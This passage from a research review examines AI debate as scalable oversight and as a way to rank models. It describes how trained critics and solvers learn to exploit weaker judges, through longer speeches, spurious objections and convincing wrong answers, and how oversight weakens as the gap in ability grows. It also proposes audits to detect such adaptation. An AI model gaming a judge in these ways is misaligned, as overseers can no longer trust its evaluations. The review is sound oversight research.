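The debates narrowed the judge's choice to two answers, one of which was always right, so guessing at random would give 50%. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, judges who read debates were right only 33% to 44% of the time, so the arguments seem to have misled them. Comparing debate with the judge's unaided accuracy of 19.6% exaggerates its benefit, because the unaided judge had to choose from all the options.

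Cooperation helped the weakest judges most. Jiang and colleagues, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, also tried GPT-4 as a judge and ranked the three judges on each dataset by their unaided accuracy. Cooperation did better than debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judge, but did worse by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the other two.

When the two experts cooperate, the result depends almost entirely on them. They agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607. If they agree on a wrong answer, the judge will therefore almost certainly endorse it. Jiang and colleagues assume that both experts are honest, whereas debate is meant to work even when one of them isn't.

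### Why the results differ

The largest gains from debate come from evidence that the debaters can see and the judge can't. A judge who hasn't read a story can learn a lot from one genuine quotation without any special ability. The best support for this comes from Kenton and colleagues, who kept the debaters and judges the same and found a clear advantage over the judge answering alone only when there was an article to hide from the judge. Rahman and colleagues' experiment falls somewhere between having hidden evidence and having none, because GPT-4o could cite sources the judges hadn't read.

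When the judge has the same information as the debaters, debate can help only if the debaters know or notice something the judge doesn't. But a large gap in ability isn't enough. Gemma 7B was the weakest judge Kenton and colleagues tested, and debate made it less accurate. Debate seems to work best for a judge who couldn't find a mistake alone but can recognise it once a debater points it out.

A judge's existing opinions matter because they determine how much the judge can improve. Carro and colleagues found that people who were less confident before the debate gained about four points more than those who were more confident, though this difference could be due to chance.

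How much debate appears to help judges can depend on the baseline. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* compared debate to one consultant and to two consultants who argued for opposite answers without responding to each other. On easy questions, judges were right 82.5% of the time with debate, 73.5% with one consultant and 82.2% with two. On hard questions, the figures were 65.7%, 56.7% and 62.0%. Debate beat one consultant by nine points on both sets, but most of that gain came from hearing both sides. The exchange between the debaters added 0.3 points on easy questions and 3.7 on hard ones.

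### Replies from defenders of debate

Kenton and colleagues remain optimistic despite their mixed results. They point out that developers train models to answer questions directly, while judging a debate is an unfamiliar task, so a little training on debates might make the same models much better judges. Elasky and colleagues' findings make this plausible, since some of their judges could check a solution but stopped doing so when a critic spoke, a habit that training might correct. However, this is a prediction about future judges, and it doesn't help Cao and Zhao, who used ordinary models with a short prompt.

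Another reply is that the debaters weren't good enough. When GPT-4 debated before human judges in 2023, it responded less directly to its opponent than people did, and 35% of the material it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. Today's models are far better. The newest models in Elasky and colleagues' tests produced some of the largest gains, but they worked on logic puzzles while most of the other models wrote code, so the type of task could also explain the difference.

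Defenders also note that Irving and colleagues proposed debate for training models, whereas nearly all of these studies only prompted models to debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) supports this argument: a weaker judge stayed reliable during debate training but not when a single model trained against it. Evaluation by debate, though, has to work with models as their developers release them.

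### From accuracy to ranking

Cao and Zhao's tournaments use MMLU-Pro and GPQA questions, which have no hidden source text, so the most relevant results come from studies where the judge sees everything the debaters see. Those results give little reason to expect a weak judge to pick the right answer reliably. A weak judge could still rank debaters correctly while often choosing the wrong answer, and high accuracy wouldn't prove that it can rank them.

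Unusually, Jiang and colleagues had two different models debate each other. In each pair, one model was right more often. A judge who ignored the arguments and always sided with that model would have scored 64.6% on the disputed questions, better than the actual judges did with debate or cooperation. So the judges weren't consistently recognising the more accurate model. This isn't a fair test of ranking, though, because the models never swapped sides and the more accurate one may not have been the better debater.

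The kind of error a judge makes may be more informative than its error rate. Suppose a judge accepts a critic's objections without checking them, as some of Elasky and colleagues' judges seem to have done. In Cao and Zhao's format, Con always objects to the reference answer, so that judge would tend to favour Con whichever model played it. The two models would then finish close to a tie, even if one argued far better.

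## What happens when debaters are optimised to win

Cao and Zhao ranked models that presumably nobody had optimised to persuade their judge. A widely read ranking would give developers a reason to do this. A developer could train a model on the judge's verdicts, or have it draft many speeches and submit the one the judge is most likely to prefer. The model would then win more debates, either because it reasons better or because it has adapted to that judge's weaknesses.

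### Persuasiveness and truth

Khan and colleagues define persuasiveness by win rate, so one debater is more persuasive than another if it wins more than half of their debates once both have argued for each answer. Win rate can be measured without an answer key, so it is a convenient target for optimisation. But a debater could become more persuasive without helping the judge find the truth.

To see whether the two go together, Khan and colleagues treated each debater as two players. One always argues for the correct answer and has the rating C, while the other always argues for the incorrect answer and has the rating I. When A has the correct answer,

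chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((I_B − C_A)/400))

A debater's correct-side advantage is the gap between its two ratings, C − I. When two copies of the same model debate, the judge's accuracy depends only on this gap. The judge is right 50% of the time with no advantage, 76% with an advantage of 200 points and 91% with 400.

In a tournament of 20 debaters, models were more persuasive when they had the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Many of the debaters used best-of-N selection, in which a model drafts N versions of a speech and a second model, here GPT-4-Turbo, picks the most persuasive. GPT-4-Turbo wasn't given the story the question was about or told which answer was correct, yet selection helped the correct side more. When each debater argued against a copy of itself on 400 new questions, the judge was also more accurate with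 the higher-rated debaters.

Consultants, who argue without an opponent, by contrast made the judge less accurate as they became more persuasive, because selection improved their arguments for wrong answers more than their arguments for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that developers' training had already made the models good at defending correct answers, which left more room to improve their arguments for wrong ones.

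A growing correct-side advantage is good for finding the truth but makes ranking harder, because it pulls win rates towards 50%. Suppose A's two ratings are each 100 points higher than B's, and both models have the same correct-side advantage. The formula above then gives these results, and the last column shows how many independent debates would give an 80% chance of detecting A's lead:

| Correct-side advantage | Judge accuracy | A's win rate | Debates needed |
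|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% | 90 |
| 200 | 74% | 60% | 170 |
| 400 | 90% | 55% | 810 |

Kenton and colleagues found a weaker link between persuasiveness and judge accuracy. All five of their debaters did better when arguing for the correct answer, but on questions without a source text this advantage didn't clearly grow with the debater's rating. Picking the best of four drafts raised Gemini Pro 1.5's rating without making the judge significantly more accurate. Selection may have helped the model about equally whether it argued for the correct or the incorrect answer, which would raise its rating without changing accuracy. Cao and Zhao's questions have no source text either, so this result is more relevant to their method.

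### Training and selecting debaters

Training changes the model itself, whereas best-of-N selection only chooses among speeches the model can already write. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, researchers trained Llama 3 8B to debate stories that the judge couldn't read. At each turn, the model wrote two versions of a speech and continued the debate from both. The judge's confidence at the end showed which version had worked better, and the model learned to favour that version. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts to make its confidence more reliable.

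Training raised the model's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. Judge accuracy in debates between identical copies rose by only four percentage points, though this rise was very unlikely to be due to chance. Since that accuracy depends on how much more persuasive the model is when arguing for the correct answer than for the incorrect one, most of the added persuasiveness probably helped it argue for both.

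After training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, so the judge had more evidence. Consultants also became more convincing with training, but the judge became no more accurate. By the end of training, 98% of the material the consultants quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first.

The researchers then replaced the judge with GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training. Across versions of the debater, win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. This suggests that the debaters had mostly learned things that worked on both judges, while the consultants had adapted more to the one they trained against. This is good evidence for debate, but the two judges may share weaknesses because OpenAI developed both. The result also may not carry over to MMLU-Pro or GPQA, where debaters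 have no hidden story to quote.

In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, used best-of-N selection to estimate how training would affect newer models on tasks with nothing hidden from the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged every combination. The researchers could then calculate the effect of different amounts of selection from the same set of speeches. If they order N solutions by the judge's score, from 1 for the lowest to N for the highest, the chance that the best of n random draws is the solution in position r is

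(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of selection with one draw and an 18% chance with ten.

Without a critic, selecting programming solutions by the judge's score raised their win rate but made them less accurate. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points, so optimising for a weak judge isn't always harmful. Adding a critic to the programming problems lowered the win rate and raised accuracy. Choosing the most effective critiques made no further detectable difference, which suggests that having an opponent mattered more than optimising it. But the experiment covered only 28 problems, so a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed. A rebuttal from the solver helped on programming and puzzles but reduced accuracy on formal proofs.

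### Training against a weaker judge

In the most direct test, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. They used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge and left it unchanged. The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

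The model played both roles, writing a solution and then attacking it. The judge read the exchange and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the rest. The researchers compared this with training on the judge's votes without a critic, and with training on the reference answers:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
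|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Reference answers | 77.3% |

Adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with reference answers. This estimate comes from three training runs without a critic, four with one and a single run with reference answers, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The critic made a larger difference after accuracy peaked. Without one, the judge rated solutions more favourably as they got worse, whereas with one, its verdicts matched correctness for much longer and accuracy held up.

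This worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critic's speeches. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer speeches and won almost every debate, so the judge must have rejected many correct solutions. Untrained judges already favour longer speeches, and the critic learned to exploit that preference during training. The blog post that accompanies *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that the solver's accuracy collapsed in these runs.

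Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented the collapse, but critics still relied partly on emphasis and overstatement. A short limit can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. The researchers expect critics to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They also describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, where the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

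A misleading critic may be acceptable in training, because the Google DeepMind team discards the critiques afterwards and keeps only the model's ability to write solutions. In a ranking, however, a win as Con counts as much as a win as Pro, so a model trained to exploit the judge as Con could outrank models that reason better. If every developer trained its model this way, Con would win nearly every debate and the models would tie. Cao and Zhao's format would be especially vulnerable to this because their published prompts set no word limit.

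Two obvious safeguards did little in the same experiments. The researchers told most critics to confirm correct solutions and not to mislead the judge, but training for wins overrode the instruction. They also had the judge choose the better of two solutions instead of marking one, but the model learned to exploit this even faster, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness.

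Keeping a tournament's questions private would protect it against memorised answers, but may not protect it against a model that has adapted to the judge. What the model learned about convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than what it learned about mathematics. The researchers suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses are similar on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific.

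A better judge helps. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics in 12 combinations of model and judge, without a critic. Average accuracy on new problems never rose more than four points above its starting level, while the judges accepted more and more answers. In one combination, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% as accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less, as were larger judges within a model family. But 12 combinations were too few to separate the effect of the judge's quality from the effect of the gap in ability between judge and model. In 11 of them the judge was also at least as large as the model, so the study offers little evidence about judges weaker than the models they assess.

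### Wider gaps in ability

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated what happens as the gap in ability between debaters and a weaker judge widens. They rated each model separately as a judge and as a debater, and compared both ratings with its Chatbot Arena rating, their measure of general ability. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but debaters' ratings stayed flat, which the researchers expected because the two debaters work against each other. The results were similar on two other datasets, but on a fourth the judges' ratings barely rose either.

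They then extended the fitted lines to larger gaps. When the debaters are 400 points ahead of the judge, people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven. The estimated chance of successful oversight at that gap is 51.7%, barely above the 50% that guessing would give, and it falls further for stronger debaters.

This is an extrapolation from prompted models, and it concerns the judge's accuracy. A judge with 50% accuracy can still rank debaters, and in principle has the most room to separate them. But if its verdicts no longer track the truth, organisers have less reason to believe that debaters win because of what they know. It is therefore more important to find out why a model wins when the gap in ability between judge and debaters is wide.

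### Better reasoning or adaptation to the judge

One way to interpret a higher win rate is to check which side the model improved on. Suppose a model wins 65% of its debates against a fixed opponent when defending the correct answer and 35% when defending an incorrect one, for an overall rate of 50%. After training, it wins 60% overall. If its new rates are 85% and 35%, it has become better at defending the truth. If they are 65% and 55%, it is misleading the judge more often.

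The second pattern is a warning sign but not proof of adaptation, because finding and defending the most plausible wrong answer takes knowledge. Someone would need to read the speeches to see whether the model had found subtler errors to argue for or had just become more forceful.

A judge that the developer has never trained against is a better test. If the extra wins come from one judge's quirks, they should disappear under another. Organisers should allow for the possibility that the new judge is weaker, since a weak judge shrinks every gap between debaters. Suppose training raises a model's win rate from 60% to 70% under the usual judge, and the unseen judge normally preserves 54% of the usual gap, as GPT-3.5-Turbo did compared with GPT-4-Turbo. A general improvement should then raise the win rate under the unseen judge from about 55% to 61%, while adaptation only to the usual judge would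 leave it at about 55%. Reliably telling these apart would take around 1,300 independent debates with each version of the model.

But judges can share weaknesses. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts about school mathematics problems, while suppressing their reasoning. The share of answers that passed rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy stayed at 20%. The wrong answers also convinced judges from the Llama and Gemma families, and a strict panel of three model families still accepted 55% of them. No opponent pointed out the errors, so debate might do better. Still, the result shows that convincing unseen judges doesn't establish better reasoning.

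Hidden reference answers can help with this problem. Organisers could have the model answer new questions by itself before and after training, and mark the results against answers that neither the model nor its developer has seen. In Cao and Zhao's debates, Pro receives the reference answer, so winning doesn't show that the model could have found it. If a model's win rate has risen under the usual judge, the two checks together narrow down the explanation:

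| Win rate under unseen judges | Accuracy on new questions | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Better reasoning |
| Rises | Unchanged | Clearer arguments, or a weakness the judges share |
| Unchanged | Rises | More knowledge, but extra wins from adapting to the usual judge |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Adaptation to the usual judge |

The new questions have to be hard enough to leave room for accuracy to rise. If the model already answers 95% of them correctly, we can learn little from an unchanged score. Debate was meant to reduce the need for new hard questions, but checking for adaptation still requires some. A small set reserved for audits would take less work to write than a complete new test.

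For tasks with no reference answers, the blog post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggests using a more powerful judge that is held back from training. This could work for smaller models, but when the debaters are the most capable models available, there is no stronger judge to use.
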